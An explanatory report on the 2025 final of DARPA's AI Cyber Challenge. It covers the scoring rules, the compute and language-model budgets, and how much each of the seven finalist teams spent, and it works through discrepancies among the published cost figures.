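# What the AI Cyber Challenge finalists spent on computing and language models

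## The 2025 final and what the systems had to do

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition for computer programs that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers call such a program a cyber reasoning system (CRS). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). Seven teams reached the final in the summer of 2025. Each team entered one system, which had a fixed budget for rented cloud machines and for calls to commercial large language models (LLMs).

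The organisers recorded what the systems spent, so the final provides evidence of what it costs to have such a system find and fix a vulnerability. The published figures differ widely. DARPA's results page, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), gives an average of about $152 per competition task. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides by DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, for the prize ceremony that August, gives total spending of $359,000 and 54 planted vulnerabilities found, or about $6,600 each. Both figures describe the same round, but the first is per task and the second is per planted vulnerability found. These units come from the competition's rules.

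### The format of the final

The semifinal cut the field from 42 teams to seven. It ended in August 2024 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, and each of the seven received $2 million to continue (DARPA, 2024). Three unscored exhibition rounds followed in April, May and June 2025. The scored final round opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for 142.7 hours, just under six days.

Under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the teams lost access to their own cloud accounts when the round opened. From then on, each system received challenges, worked on them and submitted results by itself. Online, it could reach only the organisers' server, the approved commercial models and the resources it needed to build the software. If a system broke down, its team could not restart it.

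The fullest account of the challenges is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge". It lists 48 scored challenge projects from 24 open-source codebases, 14 in C and ten in Java. The smallest codebase, the image library libexif, has 16,000 lines of code, and the network analyser Wireshark has 4.9 million. The organisers left five further challenges out of the scores because those challenges lacked the testing programs that scoring required. They planted 63 vulnerabilities in the scored projects. Most were written by hand and modelled on old bugs, so that a language model could not simply recall them from its training data. A system could also earn points by showing that a real, unplanted flaw could crash the software.

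### One vulnerability, from discovery to a bundled patch

One of the 63 was in FreeRDP, an open-source program for controlling a computer remotely. The organisers issued it as a delta scan, which covers a single change to a codebase and allows six hours. The change affected 373 lines in ten files, in a codebase of about 457,000 lines, and introduced a heap-based buffer overflow, a flaw in which code writes past the end of a block of memory. Teams earn points in a delta scan only for flaws that the change introduces or exposes. A full scan covers the whole codebase and allows 12 hours. The scored round had 32 delta scans and 16 full scans.

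To show that it had found the overflow, a system had to make FreeRDP fail. Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds chosen input to the code under test, and FreeRDP has seven. Harnesses are traditionally used for fuzzing, which means running the code on many generated inputs until one makes it fail. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing on the same vulnerabilities, with 16 processor cores for each harness and up to six hours a run. Three runs did not find the FreeRDP overflow, although at least one finalist's system had found it. The researchers attribute finds like this mainly to the language models, which could read the change and work out what input would reach the faulty code. This is an inference, because the systems ran many techniques at the same time and their logs are too incomplete to link a given find to any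 one of them.

A proof of vulnerability, or PoV, is an input that makes the code fail. The system sent the PoV and the name of the harness to the organisers' server, and the organisers ran the input again to check that it caused the same crash. A crash caused by a defect in the harness itself earned nothing.

The system then had to write a patch, a change to the source code that removes the flaw and leaves the program working as intended. A boundary check was enough to fix the FreeRDP overflow, and Zhang and colleagues class it as a textbook repair. The organisers applied each patch, rebuilt the program and ran its functional tests. After the deadline they also ran every PoV that any team had submitted for that vulnerability, plus their own, and a patch failed if any of these inputs still crashed the program. A team needed its own PoV before it could score a patch in the semifinal, but not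 in the final.

While the systems worked, the organisers also sent them 13 reports in SARIF, a standard format for describing suspected flaws found by static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it. Eight reports were true, including one that described the FreeRDP overflow, and five were false. A system responded with a SARIF assessment, which judged the report "correct" or "incorrect" and gave a written reason. It could also submit a bundle, which stated that particular PoVs, patches or SARIF reports concerned the same vulnerability. Bundles save maintainers the work of matching crash reports with proposed fixes.

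### How the points worked

At full value a PoV earned 2 points, a patch 6 and a correct SARIF assessment 1. The value fell steadily as the clock ran, to half at the deadline. DARPA's scoring guide multiplies each value by

0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

where the clock for a SARIF assessment starts when the report arrives. A correct bundle of PoV and patch added half of what those two had earned. If the bundle also included a matching SARIF report it gained 3 more points, which makes 7 the most a bundle could bring.

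Suppose a system submits its PoV for the FreeRDP overflow after an hour and a half. With four and a half of the six hours left, the multiplier is 0.875 and the PoV earns 1.75 points. A patch at three hours earns 6 × 0.75, or 4.5. If the SARIF report arrives at two hours and the system answers it correctly at three, the answer earns 0.875. Bundling all three adds 3.125 + 3, or 6.125. The total is 13.25 points, compared with 1.75 for a system that submitted only the PoV at the same time.

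That spread affects any cost figure, because a team that patches and bundles what it finds has a much lower cost per point, even when finding it cost as much as it cost everyone else. The $152 figure depends on a similar unit. Carney's slide defines a task success as a PoV, a patch, a SARIF assessment or a bundle, so this one overflow could count as four successes. In the breakdown by Zhang and colleagues, PoVs earned 29% of the seven teams' combined points, patches 42% and bundles 26%.

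Mistakes cost points in two ways. A bundle with a wrong pairing turned its value into a deduction. (The guide's formula removes the SARIF bonus in that case, which makes −4 the worst result, although Zhang and colleagues give −7.) In addition, the organisers multiplied the whole score for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier,

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of a system's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. Take the system above, with its four good submissions, and add four patches that fix nothing. Half of its submissions are now accurate, so r = 0.5. The multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375, and the 13.25 points become 12.42. Four useless patches have cost it 0.83 of a point. At r = 0.9 the loss is about a hundredth of one per cent, while at r = 0.2 it reaches 41%. The formula therefore forgave a good deal of guessing and punished only systems that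 were wrong most of the time.

A second PoV for a vulnerability that the system had already proved did not change r, and neither did a patch that built correctly but broke a functional test. Extra patches for the same vulnerability did count as inaccurate, which gave teams a reason to hesitate before submitting another.

### The seven teams

The final scores and points below come from Carney's slides. The points for each kind of submission are before the accuracy multiplier is applied. The accuracy column gives the share of accurate submissions over the whole round.

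| Team | System | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 91% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 89% | 219.4 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 44% | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 54% | 153.7 |
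| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 95% | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 89% | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 43% | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta won $4 million for first place, Trail of Bits $3 million for second and Theori $1.5 million for third. Team Atlanta is made up of researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Trail of Bits is a New York security company, and Theori has staff in the United States and South Korea. Trail of Bits finished ahead of Theori because its submissions were more accurate. Before the accuracy multiplier was applied, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points, mostly because it submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges.

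The systems relied on language models to very different degrees. Atlantis ran several bug-finding modules in parallel and eight patching agents, because its team wanted to include any technique that could contribute something distinct. Buttercup broke each job into small fixed steps and gave them to mid-priced models. RoboDuck left far more of the decisions to its models, and FuzzingBrain combined plain fuzzing with 23 separate LLM strategies. Artiphishell coordinated 53 components. BugBuster used conventional fuzzing and program analysis to find bugs, with models in supporting roles such as writing starting inputs. Lacrosse also built its search around fuzzing, and for patches it tried cheaper models before more expensive ones.

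The ranking reflects reliability as much as skill. Zhang and colleagues report that Buttercup showed no activity after the third of the round's seven phases and RoboDuck none after the fourth. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability and then crashed. BugBuster earned the second-highest PoV score of the seven, but a bug in the code that submitted its patches limited it to 14 patch points. A system's low spending may therefore mean only that it had stopped working.

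### Where the cost figures come from

The spending figures come from four documents, all written by people who ran the competition or took part in it. Carney's slides give totals for the whole field. DARPA's results page, dated 8 August 2025, gives the average per task but no dollar total. DARPA has since corrected the number of planted vulnerabilities on the page from 70 to 63, and the text now refers to "63 challenges", although 63 is the number of vulnerabilities. Neither the slides nor the results page breaks the spending down by team.

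Trail of Bits (2025) published the first breakdown by team a day after the ceremony, in a table of LLM spend, compute spend and cost per competition point. The company was presenting its own system as cheap to run, and DARPA had not yet released the full competition data. But Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' complete database, give the same compute and LLM spend for every team, to within rounding. The agreement rules out a copying error, but it is weaker evidence that the amounts themselves are right, because both tables very probably come from the organisers' records. Under the rules, the organisers calculated LLM use from telemetry, the logs that each system sent them about its own activity, so a system that logged badly could look cheaper than it was.

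*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's own report, describes how Team Atlanta divided its budget among the parts of its system before the round began. These allocations differ from what the system went on to spend.

The 2026 survey is the most detailed of these sources and has the closest ties to the contestants. Nine of its 21 authors, including the last author, Taesoo Kim, also signed Team Atlanta's report. Others work at Texas A&M University, the base of the Fuzzing Brain team, and at SIFT, the company behind Lacrosse. Six more are from Kudu Dynamics, a contractor that helped to organise the competition. These ties gave the authors access to the database, the source code of all seven systems and conversations with every team. The teams also read the relevant passages before submission. There is little room for bias in the dollar amounts, but more in the explanations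 of why one system beat another, because there the winner's colleagues are judging their rivals.

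## The budgets and the rules for spending them

In the scored round, each team could spend up to $85,000 on machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and up to $50,000 on calls to commercial language models. These budgets came to $135,000 per team and $945,000 for all seven. The teams together spent only $359,000, or 38% of the total, so dividing $945,000 by the number of vulnerabilities found gives a cost per vulnerability about 2.6 times too high.

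DARPA's June 2025 guide contains the spending rules but no dollar amounts for the rounds. The organisers promised to announce the amounts at least 30 days before each round opened. Zhang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both give $85,000 and $50,000 for the final. Those two groups share members, but lkmidas, a member of the rival team 42-b3yond-6ug, gives the same amounts in *Two-year Recap*, a blog post written about 12 hours before the results came out.

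### How the budgets grew

In the August 2024 semifinal, each system had four hours and could spend up to $100 on model calls per challenge, according to Trail of Bits' April 2025 blog post *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup*. Computing had no dollar budget. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), every system ran on three machines of the same type, each with 64 virtual processor cores and 256 GB of memory, and teams could not rent more. All model calls went through a relay server that the organisers ran, and teams could not use models they had trained themselves.

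The semifinal covered five codebases, and each team had about $500 for model calls across all of them. The $50,000 for the final was 100 times as much, partly because the competition was larger. The final had 53 challenges, including five unscored ones, so the model budget was about $940 per challenge, roughly nine times the semifinal's $100. The 42-b3yond-6ug member remembers the semifinal budgets as "hundreds of times lower", which overstates the difference for model calls. There is no ratio to calculate for computing.

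For the final, the organisers gave each team an Azure subscription with a dollar limit and let it choose its own machines. The limits rose over the three exhibition rounds. The amounts for the first two rounds come from Trail of Bits and those for the third from Kim and colleagues.

| Round | Azure budget | Model-call budget | Challenges | Combined budget per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition 1, April 2025 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $15,000 |
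| Exhibition 2, May 2025 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 18 | $1,667 |
| Exhibition 3, June 2025 | $50,000 | $30,000 | 30 | $2,667 |
| Scored round, June 2025 | $85,000 | $50,000 | 53 | $2,547 |

The last column is the budget divided by the number of challenges, and the sources disagree on that number. For the second round, the organisers had announced between 15 and 30 challenges; the table's figure of 18 comes from Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the slides of a talk the team gave after the prize ceremony. The same slides give 26 challenges for the third round, where the table uses 30, and lkmidas gives 60 for the scored round, where the table uses 53. With 26 and 60, the last two rows become $3,077 and $2,250. The higher count for each of these rounds (30 and 60) may be the one the organisers announced in advance, but no source explains the difference.

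On either count, the budget per challenge did not rise between the third exhibition round and the scored round. The total budget rose because there were more challenges. This fits the organisers' statement that they set each budget by the volume and type of work they expected to send.

In April 2025 Trail of Bits wrote that teams now had $1,000 or more for each challenge, against $100 in the semifinal. The $1,000 appears to be the second exhibition round's combined budget of $30,000 spread over 30 challenges, so it includes computing, while the $100 was for model calls alone. The comparable figure is $333 to $667 per challenge, which is the $10,000 for model calls spread over 15 to 30 challenges. Zhang and colleagues describe the final's budgets as "hundreds of dollars per challenge", but that fits only the model-call budget. Computing and model calls together come to more than $2,500 per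 challenge.

The exhibition rounds let teams find out what their systems cost to run. In the first, Buttercup found and patched a vulnerability in each of the two challenges for about $1,000 of the available $30,000. Trail of Bits had rebuilt Buttercup almost from scratch after the semifinal, partly so that it could easily change the scale and cost of a deployment from one round to the next. The 42-b3yond-6ug team started with a fixed number of machines and decided after the second round that this would no longer work. It then had to learn how to make Azure add and remove machines as the workload changed.

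### What each budget covered

The organisers supplied and paid for the Azure subscriptions. The Azure budget covered every cost a team incurred through its subscription for that round. The team's system had to be running and working on Azure when the round opened. A machine that was idle while waiting for the next challenge therefore used up the budget just as a busy one did.

The model budget covered calls to commercial services that the organisers had approved. The organisers issued the access keys and priced the calls at the providers' public list prices, even though Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the competition $350,000 in model credits, according to CyberScoop. The model figures therefore show what an ordinary customer would have paid for the same calls at the time, which may differ from what the organisers paid. The budget rules contain no similar commitment on Azure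 prices.

The rules banned outside computing and non-public services unless they were on the organisers' approved list, so teams could not get round the limits by paying for extra capacity elsewhere.

A team could use its own model and train it beforehand, but the model had to run on Azure during the round. The organisers had to be able to reproduce the model and had to approve it at least seven days before the round opened. The team also had to release the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. Running the model counted as computing, so it drew on the $85,000 computing budget, not the $50,000 for language models.

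The split between the budgets made it less attractive for a team to run its own model. Every hour on a machine with graphics processors took money from fuzzing and building the software, while the $50,000 for calls to commercial models could not be spent on anything else. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams adapted open models but only one, Team Atlanta, deployed them. They attribute this to the uncertainty and cost of training and the difficulty of getting data for it, compared with prompting a strong commercial model. They do not mention the split between the budgets, which gave teams another reason to prefer commercial models.

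A team with money left could also be unable to call the model it wanted when it needed it, because each provider caps how much a customer can send to a given model in a given time. The competition left those caps to the providers. To use up $50,000 over 142.7 hours, a system would have had to average about $350 an hour, and spend far more at busy times if it was idle at others. BugBuster was already hitting the caps in its patching and input-writing components in the second exhibition round, when it had only $10,000 to spend. Its team then had to watch how many copies of each component ran at once. Kim and colleagues list higher Anthropic limits for the final, which eased the problem but did not remove it.

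### What happened when a budget ran out

If a system went over either budget, only what it had submitted before then counted towards its score. The two budgets were separate, so money left in one could not cover overspending in the other.

A system that spent $500 an hour on model calls from the start would reach $50,000 after 100 hours, with 42.7 hours, or about 30% of the round, left. It could earn nothing in that time, however much of its Azure budget remained, even for inputs that ordinary fuzzing found without any model calls.

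This was a harsh penalty for a system that nobody could adjust during the round, so any spending controls had to be in the software before it began. The details announced before each round included the number of challenges of each type, the approximate time allowed for them and the most that could be open at once. The teams could use these to set an average allowance per challenge, but they did not know which codebases they would get, and some were far more expensive to build and test than others.

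According to the organisers' figures, no team reached either limit in the scored round, so no team lost points because of the rule. The rule may still have affected spending, because a team worried about it would have kept part of its budget in reserve.

### Why there was no reward for saving

The scoring formula did not include cost. Theori also says, in its account of the competition, that the organisers fixed the budget and that the amount a team actually spent did not affect its score.

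Speed did affect the score, and more machines can often make a system faster. Suppose that renting extra machines lets a system submit both its PoV and its patch for a delta scan one hour earlier. Because the window is six hours, the time multiplier rises by 1/12, which adds 2/12 of a point for the PoV and 6/12 for the patch. A correct bundle of the two adds half of their combined gain, or 4/12. The total gain is one point, provided the submissions are accurate and no other penalty applies. In a full scan, which has a 12-hour window, the gain is half a point.

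Teams gained nothing from money they saved by not renting machines. A point could matter a great deal, since second place finished 8.7 points ahead of third and won $1.5 million more. The sensible strategy was to spend wherever it might earn points and keep just enough in reserve to stay under the limits.

Team Atlanta tried to do this. For two of its three bug-finding modules, it chose the size of each harness's machines based on the Azure money it had set aside. The team says it made full use of both budgets, although it left 13% of the Azure budget and 41% of the model budget unspent. According to Kim and colleagues, it divided the money to work on as many challenges as possible at the same time while keeping the system reliable. A team trying to find each vulnerability as cheaply as possible might have built a different system.

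Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers meant the budgets to be generous, so that a shortage of resources would not limit what teams could try. They contrast this with individual developers and small teams, who need something that runs cheaply on one machine, and suggest that a future competition could have a separate track with tight limits. The 2025 final is therefore weak evidence of how cheaply these systems could have done the same work, since teams had no reason to economise and some of their spending probably bought very little.

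A team could gain at most unscored recognition for spending less. DARPA's June guide mentions efficient use of resources among the qualities that might earn a system a distinction. Less than three weeks before the scored round, the guide still left the details of these distinctions open. It said they would not affect the result, so it seems unlikely that a team would give up points to win one.

Teams had even less reason to spend on the five unscored challenges, which had no harnesses. These were optional and had no budget of their own, so any work on them had to come out of the same $135,000. The organisers had promised never to run them at the same time as scored challenges, so the two did not compete for machines, but unscored challenges could still use up money that a system would need later. At least one team, FuzzingBrain, prepared for them anyway, and one of its 23 strategies was for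 challenges without a harness.

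## What each team spent on cloud computing and model calls

In the scored round, total spending ranged from about $8,000 for Lacrosse to more than $103,000 for Team Atlanta. The table lists the teams by final rank, with the amounts Zhang and colleagues report. Each percentage is the share of the corresponding budget that the team used, and the last row compares the seven teams' combined spending with their combined budgets.

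| Team | Compute spend | Share of $85,000 | LLM spend | Share of $50,000 | Total spend | Share of $135,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | 87% | $29,400 | 59% | $103,300 | 77% |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | 22% | $21,100 | 42% | $39,600 | 29% |
| Theori | $20,300 | 24% | $11,500 | 23% | $31,800 | 24% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | 74% | $12,200 | 24% | $75,400 | 56% |
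| Shellphish | $54,900 | 65% | $2,900 | 6% | $57,800 | 43% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | 46% | $1,100 | 2% | $39,800 | 29% |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | 8% | $600 | 1% | $7,800 | 6% |
| All seven | $276,600 | 46% | $78,800 | 23% | $355,400 | 38% |

(The survey rounds every amount to the nearest $100, so a few sums are $100 out.)

The teams spent just under half of their Azure budget, leaving about $318,000, and less than a quarter of their language model budget, leaving about $271,000.

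Computing made up 78% of the seven teams' total spending. This is partly because $85,000 of each team's $135,000 budget was for Azure, so a team that spent its whole budget would have spent 63% on computing. Six of the seven also used a larger share of their Azure budget than of their model budget, although the two shares were almost equal for Theori. One likely reason is that idle machines still cost money, while a team pays for a commercial model only when its system calls one.

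The compute column also includes some spending on language models. Team Atlanta ran its own model to help with patching. *Atlantis Infrastructure*, the team's blog post on how it built and ran its system, lists that model among four services that started before any challenge arrived. The model ran on Azure, so its cost is part of the $73,900, but no source gives the amount.

### How the teams divided their money

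Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug spent almost the same amount in total, $39,600 and $39,800. Trail of Bits spent 53% of its money on model calls and was the only team to spend more on models than on cloud computing. 42-b3yond-6ug, whose system found bugs mainly by conventional fuzzing, spent 3% on model calls. Trail of Bits scored about twice as many points, but 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of the submission bug, so the difference in scores is poor evidence that money is better spent on models.

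The teams differed far more in LLM spending than in compute spending. The highest compute spend was about ten times the lowest, while Team Atlanta spent 47 times as much on LLMs as Lacrosse. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits together accounted for 64% of all LLM spending. Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse together accounted for 6% of LLM spending but 36% of compute spending.

Some of the low figures reflect faults in the systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, Shellphish reported after the competition that it had set its LLM budget incorrectly, so $2,900 may be much less than the team meant to spend. Poor logging is a less likely explanation, because the team won an award for the best telemetry, given for reporting its model use and its system's activity, according to Carney's slides.

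Trail of Bits would probably have spent more if Buttercup had not stopped after the third of the round's seven phases. If each of the other four phases had cost as much as the average of the first three, the team would have spent about $49,000 on LLMs, nearly its whole model budget. The seven teams together would then have used 31% of their model budgets instead of 23%. This estimate is rough because the phases contained different challenges, but it shows that the low use of the model budgets was partly due to breakdowns.

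Team Atlanta's system ran through all seven phases but left $20,600 of its model budget unspent. The system set a separate limit on model spending for each challenge and for each module working on that challenge. A module that reached its limit could not simply take money that another had left unspent. The system also did almost no work on the challenges based on Apache POI, a Java library for reading Office documents, because of a fault that the team did not notice. Any money set aside for those challenges probably went unspent.

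Ranking the teams by LLM spend gives the final ranking, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain swap places, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Compute spend matches the final ranking much less closely, since the second- and third-highest spenders on Azure finished fourth and fifth. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.96 for LLM spend and final score and 0.43 for compute spend and final score. With only seven teams, a correlation of 0.43 could easily be chance.

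The 0.96 correlation is unlikely to be chance, but it does not show that a team could have placed higher by making more model calls. Four of the seven systems began work on a patch only after they had a PoV, so finding more vulnerabilities also led them to spend more on model calls. Breakdowns affected both scores and spending. When Lacrosse's system crashed, it stopped earning points and largely stopped spending money on models.

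### Why the published totals differ

Carney's slides give total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on LLMs. That leaves $277,000 for computing, which matches the table's $276,600 when rounded. But the seven teams' LLM spending adds up to $78,800, which is $3,200 less than the figure on the slide.

Rounding cannot account for the difference. Each team's figure should be within $50 of the exact amount, so the sum of all seven can be off by at most $350. The slide's $82,000 could be rounded from anything between $81,500 and $82,500. Even if both errors were as large as possible and narrowed the difference, more than $2,300 would remain.

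The table that Trail of Bits published the day after the ceremony already contained the same LLM figures, so later work on the data does not explain the lower total either. Team Atlanta also gives $73,900 and $29,400 for its own system, but those amounts probably come from the same records.

One possible cause is that, under the AIxCC (2025) scoring guide, the organisers calculated LLM spending from the systems' own telemetry, whereas Azure spending was what each subscription incurred. Two people could more easily reach different totals from telemetry, for example if one excluded incomplete records. No source confirms that this happened, and the $3,200 remains unexplained.

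The missing $3,200 hardly matters for the field as a whole, since it is about 4% of LLM spending and less than 1% of total spending. With either total, the teams used 23% of their model budget, and computing made up 77% or 78% of the spending. But the gap could matter a good deal for a single team, because it is more than Shellphish spent on models in the whole round and nearly twice the combined model spending of 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse. If most of it belonged to one of these teams, that team's LLM figure would be badly wrong.

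The table that Trail of Bits published contains a second, smaller error. It lists Lacrosse's compute spend as $7,100, its LLM spend as $631 and its total as $7,200, but the two parts add up to about $7,700. Someone may have added $63 instead of $631, but this is only a guess. The error carried over into Lacrosse's cost per point, which the company gives as $751, or $7,200 divided by 9.59 points. The correct total gives a little over $800. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives a total of $7,800, which is consistent with the parts after allowing for rounding.

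### Which companies received the model money

About 69% of the LLM spending went to Anthropic, 25% to OpenAI and 6% to Google. xAI received less than $100, all from Team Atlanta. The breakdown by team comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Team | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $20,000 | $6,600 | $2,800 | 68% |
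| Trail of Bits | $20,600 | $600 | none | 97% |
| Theori | $3,100 | $8,200 | $200 | 27% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $7,500 | $3,100 | $1,600 | 61% |
| Shellphish | $2,600 | $400 | none | 87% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $700 | $400 | none | 64% |
| Lacrosse | $300 | $400 | under $100 | 43% |
| All seven | $54,800 | $19,700 | $4,600 | 69% |

Anthropic's lead depends heavily on two teams. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits paid it $40,600 between them, or 74% of what it received from all seven. Together, the other five teams spent 50% of their model money with Anthropic and 44% with OpenAI. But five of the seven teams spent more with Anthropic than with any other company. The exceptions were Theori, which spent 71% of its model money with OpenAI, and Lacrosse, which spent so little that its choice barely affects the total.

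The models a system could use are a poor guide to where its team's money went. In their comparison of patching methods, Zhang and colleagues list Google's Gemini among the models available to 42-b3yond-6ug's patching component but record no spending on Gemini for that team. Lacrosse's patching component could also use Gemini, and the team spent less than $100 on the model.

These shares do not measure which company's models were best at finding or repairing vulnerabilities. The teams chose their models before the round, based on their own tests and the prices at the time, and no team ran the same system twice with different providers. Trail of Bits and Theori made nearly opposite choices of provider but finished within nine points of each other.

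### Why request counts give a different picture

At the prize ceremony, Carney showed each team's three most-used language models. Team Atlanta's were o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, all from OpenAI. But the team spent $20,000 of its $29,400 with Anthropic, three times what it spent with OpenAI.

Team Atlanta explains that the organisers ranked the models by number of requests, not by cost. When the team wrote this, it did not yet have exact figures for its spending with each provider, only its plan to spend almost as much with OpenAI (about $20,100) as with Anthropic (about $21,900). The later breakdown shows that it spent close to the planned amount with Anthropic but only a third of the planned amount with OpenAI, even though OpenAI's models received the most requests.

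A model's share of requests differs from its share of spending because providers charge by the amount of text, at rates that vary by model. They count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. A request may contain anything from a short question to thousands of lines of source code. Suppose a system makes 900 requests at 1 cent each to a small model and 100 requests at 30 cents each to a large one. The small model receives 90% of the requests but accounts for only $9 of the $39 spent, or 23%.

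The same mismatch appears in other teams' lists. Two of the three models that Trail of Bits used most came from OpenAI, which received 3% of the team's spending on models. All three of Lacrosse's came from OpenAI, but Anthropic received about two-fifths of what the team spent. Across the seven lists, OpenAI models fill 13 of the 21 places and Anthropic models the other eight. Anthropic received nearly three times as much money as OpenAI, so someone who had only the slides would overestimate how much the finalists relied on OpenAI. No Google model appears in the lists, although Google received $4,600.

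Carney's slides report 1.9 million LLM queries across all seven teams. The mean cost per query was therefore about 4 cents, whether calculated from the slides' total of $82,000 (4.3 cents) or the $78,800 total from the team figures (4.1 cents).

Individual teams could be far from that average. Trail of Bits says that Buttercup made more than 100,000 requests, and the team spent $21,100 on LLMs, so each request cost at most 21 cents on average. If the number was close to 100,000, Buttercup made about 5% of all the finalists' requests and accounted for 27% of their total LLM spend. The other six systems' requests would then have cost about 3 cents each on average.

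Buttercup's cost per request was high even though its designers deliberately avoided the most expensive reasoning models. It called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 most often, and nearly all of its model spending went to Anthropic. Other teams sent many of their requests to smaller models such as o4-mini and GPT-4o mini. Buttercup may also have sent more text with each request, but the published totals do not show how much of the cost came from model prices and how much from the length of the calls.

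## Hours per challenge and machines working in parallel

The scored round lasted 142.7 hours, but a system had only six or 12 hours for each challenge, and in that time it could run thousands of processor cores at once. The length of the round, the window for one challenge and the machine time used within that window are easy to confuse. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported after the prize ceremony that DARPA had given each finalist four hours of cloud computing time, but four hours was the limit per challenge in the 2024 semifinal, as Trail of Bits wrote in April 2025. In the final, the shortest window was six hours, and a team's machines could run for almost six days.

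### The round and its challenge windows

The 16 full scans had 12-hour windows and the 32 delta scans had six-hour windows. Each type therefore totals 192 hours, and the 48 scored challenges total 384 hours. The round lasted 142.7 hours, so an average of 2.7 scored challenges were open at once.

A system had to be ready for many more than that, because the organisers could have up to eight challenges open at once, according to Kim and colleagues, and released them in batches with overlapping deadlines. The round had seven phases of very unequal size. The tables in the survey by Zhang and colleagues link 38 of the 48 scored challenges to a phase, and at least 23 challenges belong to the second. The windows of those 23 add up to 186 hours, nearly half the total. With no more than eight open at once, the second phase must have lasted at least 23 hours. If eight were open throughout that phase,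 an average of only 1.7 were open during the rest of the round.

This pattern favoured systems that could add machines when challenges arrived and release them afterwards. A team that kept enough machines for eight challenges running all week would have used only about a third of that capacity.

The exhibition rounds built up to this workload. In the first, teams had at most two challenges open at once and 48 hours for each delta scan. The second allowed four at once, with eight hours for a delta scan and 24 for a full scan. From the third round on, teams had the same limits as in the final, with up to eight challenges at once, six hours for a delta scan and 12 for a full scan.

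Each step exposed new bottlenecks. lkmidas recalls that in the first exhibition round, BugBuster's fuzzers produced crashes faster than its other components could check them. In the second, the message system connecting the components crashed under heavy use.

### Converting dollars into machine time

A machine-hour is one machine running for one hour. A core-hour is one virtual core running for one hour, so a machine with 64 virtual cores uses 64 core-hours every hour. Core-hours are easier to compare because Azure rents out machines of many sizes.

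The spending data are in dollars, so the simplest measure is the average cost per hour. Team Atlanta's Azure bill of $73,900 averaged about $518 per hour of the round, and Lacrosse's averaged about $50. If a system stopped early, this average understates its hourly cost while it was running.

Kim and colleagues describe Team Atlanta's plans in enough detail to estimate core-hours roughly. The team reserved 80% of its Azure budget, or $68,000, for work on challenges and the other 20% for shared services. It expected the $68,000 to pay for about 1,500 cores during each full scan and 3,000 during each delta scan. A full scan lasts twice as long, so each type of scan would use about 18,000 core-hours. Kim and colleagues count 55 challenges, so the team budgeted about $1,240 per challenge, or 7 cents per core-hour.

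At that price, $73,900 would buy about 1.1 million core-hours, or about 7,500 cores running continuously for the whole round. The true number is probably lower, because the bill also covered storage, networking and machines with graphics processors. The system could have grown much larger at busy times. Under the plan, eight simultaneous delta scans would have needed 24,000 cores, and the team had an Azure quota of 57,500.

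These are large amounts of computing for the task. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing on the 63 planted vulnerabilities and found 34. They used 8,906 core-hours in total, about half of what Team Atlanta had planned for a single challenge.

The researchers had a much easier job, though, because they fuzzed only the harnesses they knew could reach a planted vulnerability and counted patching separately. A competing system had to search every harness, including 55 in the network library nDPI, where the organisers had planted nothing. Much of a finalist's machine time therefore went on searching code with no planted vulnerability.

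### How Atlantis divided its machines and model money

When Atlantis received a challenge, it started a manager program on a separate machine. The manager built the code, located the harnesses and calculated a budget for the challenge. It based the budget on the money left and the number of challenges still to come, so money unspent on one challenge was available for later ones.

The manager then started the other machines. Every challenge got three 64-core machines for the manager, the SARIF module and some shared tools, and five 32-core machines for patching, for a total of 352 cores. The manager split the rest of the Azure allowance equally between two bug-finding modules. One was always Atlantis-Multilang, which could handle both languages. The other was Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java, depending on the code.

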